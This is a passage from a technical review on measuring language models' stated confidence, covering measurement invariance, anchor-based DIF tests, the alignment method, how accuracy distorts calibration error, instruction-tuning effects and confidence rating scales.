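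Heavily repeated scores are also a problem, because a straight line with normal noise can't describe a model's scores when more than half are exactly 95%, as Qwen3-32B's were on the film reviews. A threshold model fits such scores better, but the usual fit indexes aren't always available for it. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) note in *IRT studies of many groups* that changes in CFI can't be used with maximum-likelihood estimates for yes-or-no items. And if one model never gives a score of 80%, the data can't determine its lower and upper thresholds for that score separately.

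When models are the respondents, having few of them makes the correlations between scores imprecise. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17, compared with about 0.02 with 1,000. A factor model based on such imprecise correlations can fit well or badly by chance. Treating answers as the respondents gives a larger sample, but the results then apply only to the models tested, and clustered questions still make the chi-square too large.

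Researchers can use simulation to set a cutoff for their own study instead of borrowing one. They fit the scalar model, use it to generate many artificial datasets with the same number of answers, score categories and clusters as the real data, and run the full sequence of invariance tests on each. Invariance holds in every artificial dataset because the scalar model generated it, so a reasonable cutoff is the drop in CFI that only 5% of the datasets exceed.

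### Anchors and partial invariance

When the scalar fit fails, the researcher usually wants to know which score is responsible. The difficulty is that the data alone may not settle this. Suppose all slopes are 1 and F's averages exceed E's by these amounts:

| Score | F's average minus E's |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 10 |
| Verbal label, converted to a number | 10 |
| Bet, converted to a number | 10 |
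| Chance of being wrong, subtracted from 100 | 0 |

F may be 10 points more certain than E, with F's intercept on the last score 10 points too low. Or the two models may be equally certain, with F's intercepts on the other three scores 10 points too high. Both explanations fit the averages perfectly.

The researcher's choice of anchors, the scores assumed to work the same way in both models, determines which other scores appear to have differential item functioning (DIF). If the percentage is the anchor, the last score has DIF, but if the last score is the anchor, the other three have it. The method is circular because finding the scores that differ requires already knowing some that don't. Choosing anchors on one set of questions and testing the remaining scores on another prevents the same chance fluctuations from influencing both steps, but the circularity remains because a biased score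 would look the same in both sets.

A difference that affects every score is worse, because comparing these scores with one another cannot reveal it. If F's average were 10 points higher on all four scores, the scalar model would fit perfectly and F would look more certain. Adding λ_j × c to every intercept has exactly the same effect on the data as raising average certainty by c. This seems a real danger with language models, since training could easily make a model sound more confident however someone asks.

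If only some scores differ, the researcher can settle for partial invariance, letting the slopes or intercepts of those scores vary while holding the rest equal. In the South African example, freeing one intercept reduced the fall in CFI to 0.010, which is the limit. Reise and colleagues concluded from their mood ratings that a comparison on the same latent scale is still possible when some items work differently. Under one common rule, two items with equal slopes and intercepts are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, while a detailed 2019 simulation found that partial invariance worked well under various conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed.

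A related method needs less data. Instead of fitting a separate model in each context, the researcher fits one model and adds the context as a predictor. With G as 0 for model E and 1 for model F,

X_ij = ν_j + λ_j W_i + β_j G_i + ε_ij and W_i = γG_i + ζ_i.

Here γ is the difference in average certainty and ζ_i is the rest of an answer's certainty. If β_j is not zero, score j has uniform DIF. The researcher has to set at least one β_j to zero, so this method needs anchors too. It also assumes equal slopes unless the researcher adds an interaction between W and G.

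### The alignment method

Freeing one intercept at a time becomes impractical with many contexts, because 50 prompts already give 1,225 pairs to compare on each score. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed the alignment method in 2014 to automate the search, and in *IRT studies of many groups* they applied it to yes-or-no items.

Alignment starts from the configural fit, with certainty set to mean 0 and variance 1 in every context. Any other choice of means α and variances ψ fits the data equally well, as long as the slopes and intercepts change to match:

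λ_new = λ/√ψ and ν_new = ν − αλ/√ψ.

The method then searches for the means and variances that make the slopes and intercepts as similar as possible across contexts. It penalises each difference between a pair of contexts by roughly the square root of its size, and minimises the total. This penalty favours a few large differences over many moderate ones.

For the four scores above, if F is 10 points more certain, one intercept differs by 10 and the total penalty is √10 ≈ 3.2. If the models are equally certain, three intercepts differ by 10 and the penalty is 9.5. If F is 7.5 points more certain, a compromise, three intercepts differ by 2.5 and one by 7.5, for a penalty of 7.5. Alignment therefore selects the first explanation. Minimising squared differences would have selected the compromise, in which every score is a little biased.

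But alignment only identifies which scores are in the majority. If F really did overstate its certainty on three of the four, the method would treat the three biased scores as normal and flag the sound one as biased. Muthén and Asparouhov warn about this case. A researcher who includes three similar prompts and one different one in effect decides the result in advance.

They also applied alignment to a test of civic knowledge, using 17 questions that students in 14 countries answered in 1999 and 2009. Chi-square tests decisively rejected both metric and scalar invariance. After alignment across all 28 country-year groups, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the slopes still differed significantly. The average, 22%, is below the 25% they suggest as a rough limit for trustworthy results, and simulations based on their estimates recovered the group averages well. Leitgöb and colleagues, who include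 Asparouhov and Muthén, later wrote that alignment depends on the true pattern being the simplest one that fits, rather than on the percentage. If that condition holds, alignment can work even with half the parameters differing.

*Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* cites simulations with groups of 100 and 1,000 in which the standard version was accurate only with large samples. Thousands of answers from each model could be enough, but 20 models answering in each language would be too few.

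With categories, whether slopes and thresholds are similar across contexts depends on whether the software fixes the variance of the noise or the total variance of the underlying response at 1. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that invariance on one scale does not imply invariance on the other. Suppose that, with the noise variance fixed at 1, the slope and threshold are both 1 in two contexts, but the variance of certainty is 1 in the first context and 3 in the second. The total variances are then 2 and 4. Rescaling them to 1 changes both the slope and the threshold to 0.71 in the first context and 0.50 in the second. Researchers should report which variance they fixed and check whether fixing the other changes the conclusion.

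Alignment suits cases where most parameters match and a few differ a lot. If nearly all differ slightly, a Bayesian method may work better. It uses a prior under which differences in slopes and intercepts are probably small, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01, which puts 95% of them within about 0.2 of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when differences are large or systematic, because the method pulls unusual parameters towards the average and distorts the others.

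### An anchored test across 11 languages

Dhar and colleagues' work on translated questions is the best example so far of how to use anchors with language models, although they tested correctness rather than confidence. They gave 102 models the maths benchmark MGSM, which has 250 problems in each of 11 languages.

They began with the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), which describes how a respondent's ability and an item's features combine to produce a response. It says that model i answers problem q correctly with probability

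P_iq = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − b_q)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and b_q the problem's difficulty. They fitted it separately in each language and took as anchors the quarter of problems whose difficulty ranks varied least.

The anchors separate the general difficulty of a language from the difficulty specific to a translated problem. For example, if the anchors are 0.8 logits harder in Telugu than in English and another problem is 2.0 logits harder, that problem has a shift of 1.2 logits. After allowing for the general difficulty of Telugu, a model with a 50% chance of solving the problem in English would have a 23% chance in Telugu. Dhar and colleagues tested each remaining problem for such a shift, using a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged problems to 5%.

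They flagged between 34% and 63% of the tested problems when comparing each language with English, with the highest rates in Swahili and Telugu. On the second benchmark, a translated version of MMLU, they flagged 21% to 69%, again with the highest rate in Swahili. For a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, the typical shift among flagged questions on the two benchmarks combined changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

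These shares exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, the average of 48% on the maths benchmark would correspond to about 36% of all 250 problems. But the anchors came from the same data as the test, and a stable rank doesn't prove that a problem works the same way in every language. If translation into Telugu had made all the anchors harder, the added difficulty would have appeared in the results as lower model ability in Telugu.

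The number of flags may also be too high, because the standard errors treat the 102 models as independent. Dhar and colleagues chose them from a public leaderboard, and Sühr and colleagues point out that many models on it derive from very few pre-trained ones. Related models probably make similar mistakes in a given language, which would make a shift look more certain than it is. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may cope better with awkward translations.

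Dhar and colleagues also could not test for non-uniform DIF, because they found no set of problems with stable slopes to serve as anchors. A similar study of confidence would probably face the same difficulty.

In principle, it would be simple to adapt the method to confidence by recording whether a model's stated confidence is at least 90%, or which of several ordered categories it falls into, instead of whether its answer is correct. A problem's b would then measure how hard it is to get a model to express that much confidence. If b shifted after translation, the models would have expressed more or less confidence on that problem than expected from the anchors. The shift still wouldn't show whether the models reported certainty differently or were actually more or less certain, since a poor translation could make them less sure.

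### Comparing stated confidence with ability

Another approach compares stated confidence with a latent variable estimated from correct and incorrect answers. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models and 100 medical questions. They combined each model with five prompts and treated the 100 combinations as examinees in a Rasch model. Separately, they showed each model the question and its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong.

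Their measure, Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE), compares this stated probability c_q with the Rasch model's error probability e_q = 1 − P_iq. Over Q questions,

LCAE = −(1/Q) Σ_q [e_q ln c_q + (1 − e_q) ln(1 − c_q)].

Lower LCAE values mean closer agreement. Two of the most able models had very different LCAEs. GPT-5, with an ability of 1.68, had an LCAE of 1.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ability of 1.45, had an LCAE of 4.13. When Chen and colleagues told the models the examinees' expected failure rate as a group on each question, Gemini's LCAE dropped to 1.59.

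LCAE is hard to compare between models because its lowest possible value differs from model to model. A model that correctly assigns a 50% chance of error to every question gets 0.69, and one that correctly assigns 10% gets 0.33. A more capable model can therefore score better without estimating its chance of error any better. Subtracting each model's lowest possible value would fix this.

Extreme answers also strongly affect the average. If the chance of error is 50% under the Rasch model, an answer of 1% gets a penalty of 2.3, so an average of 4.13 probably means that many of Gemini's answers were at or very near zero. The penalty for an answer of exactly zero is infinite whenever e_q is above zero, unless the program replaces the zero with a small number, which then influences the result.

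LCAE assumes that a model's certainty should depend only on its overall ability and the question's overall difficulty. If a model happens to know the answer to a hard question and correctly gives it a 1% chance of error, LCAE still penalises it for disagreeing with the Rasch model. The method also assumes equal slopes for all questions and treats five prompts for one model as five independent examinees. LCAE therefore measures agreement with a prediction from ability, and a difference in LCAE between two models doesn't show that they express the same certainty differently.

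### Combining probabilities with right and wrong answers

Some researchers have model outputs in two formats and want to put them on one scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined the probability that a model assigns to the correct option with plain records of whether its answer was correct. They call their method fractional-response IRT because a response can be any number from 0 to 1. Both formats have the same expected value,

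μ_iq = 1 / (1 + e^−1.702·a_q(θ_i − b_q)),

where a_q is the slope of question q and 1.702 is a conventional scaling constant. The probability of the correct option isn't stated confidence, or even confidence in the model's own answer, since the model may have chosen a different option.

In simulations built so that the shared expected value held, probabilities carried more information than right-or-wrong records. Starting from 100 models without probabilities, adding 50 with probabilities improved the estimates of the questions' slopes and difficulties slightly more than adding another 100 without.

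Real data did not fit the assumption as well. A model that gives the correct option 60% on every question has an average probability of 0.6, but it gets every question right if it always picks the most likely option. Takayama and Shimizu had both right-or-wrong records and probabilities for 22 models on MMLU, from two public leaderboards. The right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. When they converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers by taking the most likely option, accuracy on the two leaderboards was much closer, so the format probably explains much of the gap. The prompts also differed, and the remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects.

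The method requires measurement invariance but doesn't test for it. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that fitting both formats in one model does not make them equivalent. Researchers who pool percentages with verbal labels or repeated-sample agreement likewise can't assume these measures are equivalent just because a program can fit them together.

### What the latent variable is

All these tests refer to latent certainty, but it is defined statistically only as whatever the scores have in common. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat confidence as latent and many signals, including percentages, labels, token probabilities and agreement between answers, as proxies for it. They caution that these signals may not measure a single internal belief.

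Their results suggest one alternative. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong, and correlated this with each signal on two sets of maths problems. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.53 for how often a model's answer changed when they reworded the problem, 0.49 and 0.57 for solution length, and only 0.26 and 0.24 for the average uncertainty of the model's token predictions. Most of these correlations remained substantial on problems the model answered correctly, but the one for token uncertainty fell to 0.14.

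A factor analysis of several such signals might therefore find a common variable that is mostly the difficulty of the question. Two models could pass every test of invariance because their scores track difficulty in the same way, even if the scores carry no further information about whether each model's own answer is right. A researcher can check this by collecting several different answers to each question. Difficulty is the same for every answer to a given question, so any variation the scores share within that question must come from the answers.

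The tests can be run without knowing what variable lies behind the scores. A failed test means that at least one context doesn't fit the shared measurement model. Sühr and colleagues note that, after such a failure, either the test may be flawed or the construct may differ between the groups. A pass justifies comparing the two models on the variable behind the scores, but calling that variable certainty requires evidence from outside the scores.

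Experiments on a model's activations could supply some of that evidence. Kumaran and his co-authors changed the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B by copying activations from one answer to another. If the same intervention also shifted the model's verbal labels and bets, in proportion to their slopes, it would be much more likely that the common factor is an internal state that all the scores reflect. Repeating the experiment in a second model would then show whether its scores reflect the same kind of state.

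## Comparing confidence between models

Researchers often compare models by ECE and call the one with the lower figure better calibrated. ECE is a fair summary of how far confidence scores are from accuracy, but a lower ECE is weak evidence that one model reports its confidence better than another, because a model can lower its ECE by getting more answers right without changing any of its confidence scores.

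### How accuracy changes ECE

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and a fraction a of its answers are right, where a < q. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is q − a, and each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by one point.

A difference in accuracy can have a large effect on calibration error. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 expert-written questions, rejecting any that leading models could already answer. Every model tested had low accuracy and a calibration error above 70%. If a hypothetical early model answered 8% of these questions correctly and a later one answered 74%, with both reporting 90% confidence in every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy would fall from 82 points to 16. By ECE, the later model would look about five times better calibrated, although both models report confidence in the same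 way.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) comes close to an experiment on real scores. It corrected faulty questions and answer keys in the benchmark, then compared seven models' results on the affected questions before and after the corrections. Its measure of calibration error is a smoothed root-mean-square version of ECE, which also equals q − a when confidence is constant.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
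|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19%, 49% | 74, 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14%, 52% | 63, 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14%, 48% | 70, 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20%, 50% | 59, 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8%, 43% | 83, 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8%, 47% | 70, 28 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14%, 48% | 79, 44 |

For every model, calibration error fell by the same amount as accuracy rose, to within about three points. This is what one would expect if confidence stayed much the same and only the marking improved. However, some corrections changed the wording of a question, so the models' answers and scores may have changed too.

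Differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in calibration error. On the full original benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy, 40% and 39%, but calibration errors of 56 and 40, most likely because Gemini stated higher confidence. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a calibration error of 56, but their accuracies were 40% and 25%. If the gap between each model's confidence and accuracy was about the same at every confidence score, DeepSeek's average confidence was about 15 points lower than Gemini's, a difference that the equal calibration errors don't show.

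Confidence doesn't have to be constant for accuracy to matter. Let m₁ and m₀ be a model's average confidence on correct and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues show that if the model is overconfident in every bin, then

ECE = m₀ − a(1 − m₁ + m₀).

If a model's confidence averages 0.95 on correct answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, its ECE is 0.49 at 40% accuracy and 0.22 at 70%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), has the same problem. If every answer were marked "90%", it would fall from 0.75 to 0.22 as accuracy rose from 8% to 74%.

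The effect is reversed for an underconfident model, because its ECE at constant confidence is a − q, which increases with accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it gets every question wrong and 100% if it gets every question right.

ECE can also favour the less useful scores. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two models. The first, much like A in the opening example, marks every answer "90%" and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. The second is right 80% of the time and gives 95% to its correct answers and 60% to its wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, yet a user could avoid all its errors by accepting only the answers marked "95%".

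Cacioli then measured how informative confidence was in four small models, using token probabilities instead of stated scores. Accepting only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, but only from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2 9B. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. That result came largely from errors in the scoring program, which had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, mostly because it failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1 to −0.8 on one set of questions and was zero on another. With only four models, even −0.8 is weak evidence. Anyone comparing models that differ in how much they write should check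 a sample of each model's scoring by hand.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares models after removing their difference in accuracy in one of three ways. Distribution alignment is the reweighting described earlier, which equalises the two models' accuracies. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Candidate alignment has each model rate both models' answers, so that they judge the same material.

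The tests of ACE covered small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, as well as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The questions came from five benchmarks of factual knowledge, science and logical reasoning. Across 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the gap in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the gap in ECE (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's.

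Controlling for accuracy often changed which model looked better calibrated. Depending on the measure and the type of alignment, the ranking reversed in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, a rate reached with stated confidence. Between reasoning modes, the highest rate was 65% for agreement between repeated answers and 60% for stated confidence. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

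The three methods don't always agree with one another. On 1,500 trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B 72% of the time. These are the ECEs of their stated confidence:

| Answers compared | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Own answers, reweighted to 41% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Own answers, where both were right or both wrong | 0.270 | 0.276 |
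| Both models' answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model is 12 points ahead before reweighting and 7 points behind afterward. With instance alignment, the two models are nearly level, but the result still counts as a reversal because the sign of the difference has changed. When both models rate the same answers, the larger one is ahead again.

The headline rates are less impressive because they include near-ties like this one. Of the study's 720 comparisons, 265 showed a reversal. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, only 122 of those 265 stayed reversed in at least 95% of the samples.

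A reversal also doesn't prove that the weaker model reports its confidence better. Suppose a strong model marks every answer "80%" and is right 80% of the time, while a weak one marks every answer "60%" and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the strong model to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.20 and leaves the weak model's at 0. If the strong model also got right every question that the weak one did, instance alignment leaves a set on which both models are 75% accurate, giving the strong model an ECE of 0.05 and the weak one 0.15. The two methods therefore rank these models in opposite orders.

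This happens because distribution and instance alignment condition on correctness. They compare the models' confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which is a reasonable way to compare confidence behaviour. But a user who sees "90%" doesn't know whether the answer is right, and by Bayes' rule the probability that it is right depends partly on the model's accuracy. Reweighting removes the effect of that accuracy, so someone who wants to know how far to trust a "90%" from Qwen2.5 72B needs its ordinary, unreweighted calibration curve.

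ACE doesn't test measurement invariance either, because two models that express certainty in the same way can still differ under ACE if one is more certain of its mistakes. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* suggests this is a realistic concern. It compares models whose ability was reduced in different ways, such as by making them smaller or damaging part of their memory. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence, and partial or outdated knowledge produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance did.

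### Whether models share one scale of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied 20 models together instead of in pairs, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without some form of help, such as a Wikipedia passage or the list of answer options.

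Ordinary correlations between such replies are misleading when some models answer "yes" more often than others. Models E and F from the previous section are equally certain about every answer, but E answers "yes" 84% of the time and F 50%, so the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.43. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a model answers "yes" when an underlying, normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and estimate the correlation between the models' underlying quantities. For E and F, the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

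They then looked for common factors in the correlations between the models. The table gives the share of the variation that the two largest factors account for.

| Benchmark | Content | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | General knowledge | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench | Contracts | 36% | 31% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 37% | 18% |
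| OmniMath | Olympiad maths | 36% | 21% |
| MathBench | Competition maths | 25% | 12% |

On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, one factor dominates. Moran and Whiting interpret it as a difficulty scale shared by the models, with each model having a different threshold for "yes" on that scale. They extend this interpretation to LegalBench, where it is less convincing because the two factors are almost equally large. The statistical model fits badly on the maths and programming benchmarks. Some of the estimated correlation matrices have negative eigenvalues, which is impossible for a true correlation matrix, and Moran and Whiting treat the results on these benchmarks as exploratory.

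In the factual results, the models seem to share slopes but have different thresholds. Most seem to order the questions similarly and to differ mainly in how easy a question must be before they answer "yes". If so, metric invariance would roughly hold across models but scalar invariance would fail, so their average confidence could not be compared. This interpretation goes beyond Moran and Whiting, who ran no invariance test, and the conclusions about metric and scalar invariance are both uncertain.

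The slopes are uncertain because the models' loadings on the main factor differed. Moran and Whiting attribute much of this variation to noise in the estimates for models that answered "yes" almost always or almost never. The loadings follow the pattern that such noise would produce, so equal slopes are plausible but not established.

The thresholds are uncertain because the method assumes that all the models are equally certain on average, and a single yes-or-no question can't test that. Models with a high yes-rate on one benchmark tended to have a high yes-rate on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently among the highest. Stable differences between models in either threshold or certainty would explain this.

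A shared scale matters to a developer who sends each question to whichever model is more confident. Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could answer a question, and tested whether a model that answered "yes" was more likely to get it right than one that answered "no". They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship. Its average over pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, and even that small effect disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The same happened on every other benchmark except MathBench, where the average was 0.072. The MathBench effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, because the reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

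All the models' combined replies often predicted a model's accuracy better than its own replies did. On SQuAD, the share of 20 runs in which Claude 3 Haiku answered "yes" predicted its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62, while the share of all the models that answered "yes" predicted them with an AUROC of 0.75. But the combined signal was weak on questions where the models disagreed more, which is where it would have been most useful. The correlation between a question's position on the confidence scale and its position on a similar scale of actual performance was 0.59 on SQuAD, but it fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

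It is unclear how far this extends to percentages or verbal labels. The main analysis used a single reply at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, so a model that barely leaned towards "yes" counted the same as one with no doubt. The models also rated their chances before answering, whereas most stated confidence concerns an answer the model has already given. Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no replies partly because models from different companies may use graded scales differently. That choice suits their purpose, but it excludes the differences that an invariance test of graded scores is meant to detect.

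Their data suggest the yes-or-no format discards information. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and the number of hedging words. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on LegalBench, the classifier predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own replies. So the absence of model-specific information in yes-or-no replies is not good evidence that richer scores would lack it too.

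### What instruction tuning does to stated confidence

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. Comparing the two versions is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing models from different companies, because both versions contain most of the same information.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Average stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine comparisons. Llama had some of the largest increases:

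| Benchmark | Confidence, base and tuned | Accuracy, base and tuned | ECE, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 49%, 90% | 82%, 82% | 0.330, 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 47%, 91% | 71%, 76% | 0.240, 0.159 |
| MMLU | 48%, 92% | 64%, 68% | 0.166, 0.237 |

Tuning raised Llama's confidence by 41 to 44 points on every benchmark. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, Llama went from severely underconfident to mildly overconfident, so ECE fell by three-quarters while accuracy stayed the same. On the harder MMLU, nearly the same increase pushed confidence above accuracy and made ECE worse. A researcher who tested only one of these benchmarks could conclude that tuning improves calibration or that it harms it, depending on which one they chose.

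The tuned model also comes close to the hypothetical one that gives every answer the same score. Its average confidence stayed between 90% and 92%, while its accuracy varied between 68% and 82%. Average confidence minus accuracy was 0.082, 0.152 and 0.234 on the three benchmarks, within 0.01 of the measured ECEs. Nearly all the variation in the tuned model's ECE therefore came from the difficulty of the questions.

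The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a larger study of 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models. Tuned models' confidence scores also tended to bunch near the top of the scale.

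However, the prompts in that study differed between the two kinds of model. Prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while those for tuned models had written instructions about the format. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in such examples affect the scores a model gives, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed both problems. They gave base and tuned versions of six models the same plain prompt and asked for a percentage for each of the four options in every MMLU question. Exactly a quarter of the options are correct whichever model rates them, so differences in accuracy can't affect the result. ECE was higher after tuning in all six pairs, averaging 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the tuned ones. Presenting the question as a conversation, which is how people normally use tuned models, raised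 the tuned models' average to 0.61, although it lowered ECE for two of the six.

This is the clearest evidence that tuning inflates stated confidence, but it has the same limitation as candidate alignment. Three-quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong, and most were answers they would not have chosen. The results therefore don't show how often a tuned model's own answer is right when it states 90% confidence. Proskurina and colleagues' figures are more relevant to that question, and in them the higher scores were sometimes closer to actual accuracy.

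The effect of tuning may also depend on the language. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that after tuning, models became overconfident in languages with little training data, even though the tuning data did not include those languages and performance in them did not improve. A correction that works for a tuned model in English might be too small in other languages.

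None of these comparisons shows whether tuned models are more certain or only express the same certainty with higher numbers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* offers some evidence for the second explanation. The study found directions in base models' activations that raise or lower stated confidence, then added them to the activations of the tuned versions. Stated confidence moved as intended in all three model families, so tuning had not erased the internal signal. But the signal could still take higher values after tuning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure the signal's strength on the same answers before and after tuning, then compare stated confidence on answers where the signal is equally strong.

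## Comparing confidence between prompts and rating scales

Changing the wording or scale of a prompt that asks for confidence is like making a new version of a questionnaire. Psychologists who shorten or translate a questionnaire have to check whether scores on the two versions are comparable, and so does an evaluator who replaces a scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 10. The cleanest check is to have one model rate the same answers with both versions. Accuracy is then identical, so it can't distort the comparison as differences in accuracy do between models.

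### How models use a rating scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on academic knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer and then a whole number between two endpoints, where the lower meant no confidence and the upper meant absolute certainty. Only the endpoints changed between conditions. The models answered the questions again in each condition, but the number of steps on the scale changed each model's accuracy by less than one point.

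On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each score c on a scale from l to u into (c − l)/(u − l), so that 19 out of 20 and 95 out of 100 both count as 95%. The table gives the ECE on each scale for four of the models, and the average across all six.

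| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to 0–100. However, much of its advantage may come from calculating ECE with bins of equal width. When they instead used bins with equal numbers of answers, for two models on the academic questions, the advantage shrank from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.033 to 0.003 for Llama 4 Maverick. This makes the recommendation much less secure, but it doesn't prove that the scales are equally good, because such bins can combine different scores and hide errors that cancel.

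There is stronger evidence that the scale changes which scores a model gives. On the 0–100 scale, 94% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five, which correspond exactly to the 21 points of the 0–20 scale. The model could have kept almost all its scores by writing 19 instead of 95, for example. But on the academic questions, 61% of its scores on the 0–20 scale were again multiples of five, which convert to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The model still favored round numbers, but they now stood for different probabilities. An evaluator who replaces a cutoff of 95 with one of 19 will probably accept a different set of answers.

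Raising the lower endpoint also changes what a given score means. On a scale from 60 to 100, a score of 90 is three-quarters of the way up and converts to 75%, so a model that kept writing 90 regardless of the scale would appear to have lost 15 points of confidence. Raising the endpoint to 20 made little difference to the six models, but raising it to 60 increased GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.16 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.17 to 0.24. The models' scores clustered near the top of the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores covered little more than one point of the 40 available.

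Scales with unusual endpoints weakened the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On scales of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, at least 68% of every model's scores were still multiples of five. On a scale of 3–38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell well outside the permitted range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale slightly lowered Dai and Wang's main measure, the M-ratio, for all six models.

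### What the M-ratio measures

The M-ratio comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart. In a standard experiment, a person decides whether a pattern of dots moved left or right, then rates their confidence in the decision. A quantity called d′ measures how well the decisions separate the two directions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information available, and a lower ratio means they reflect only part of it. The paper also notes that recent work disputes whether the ratio is independent of task ability.

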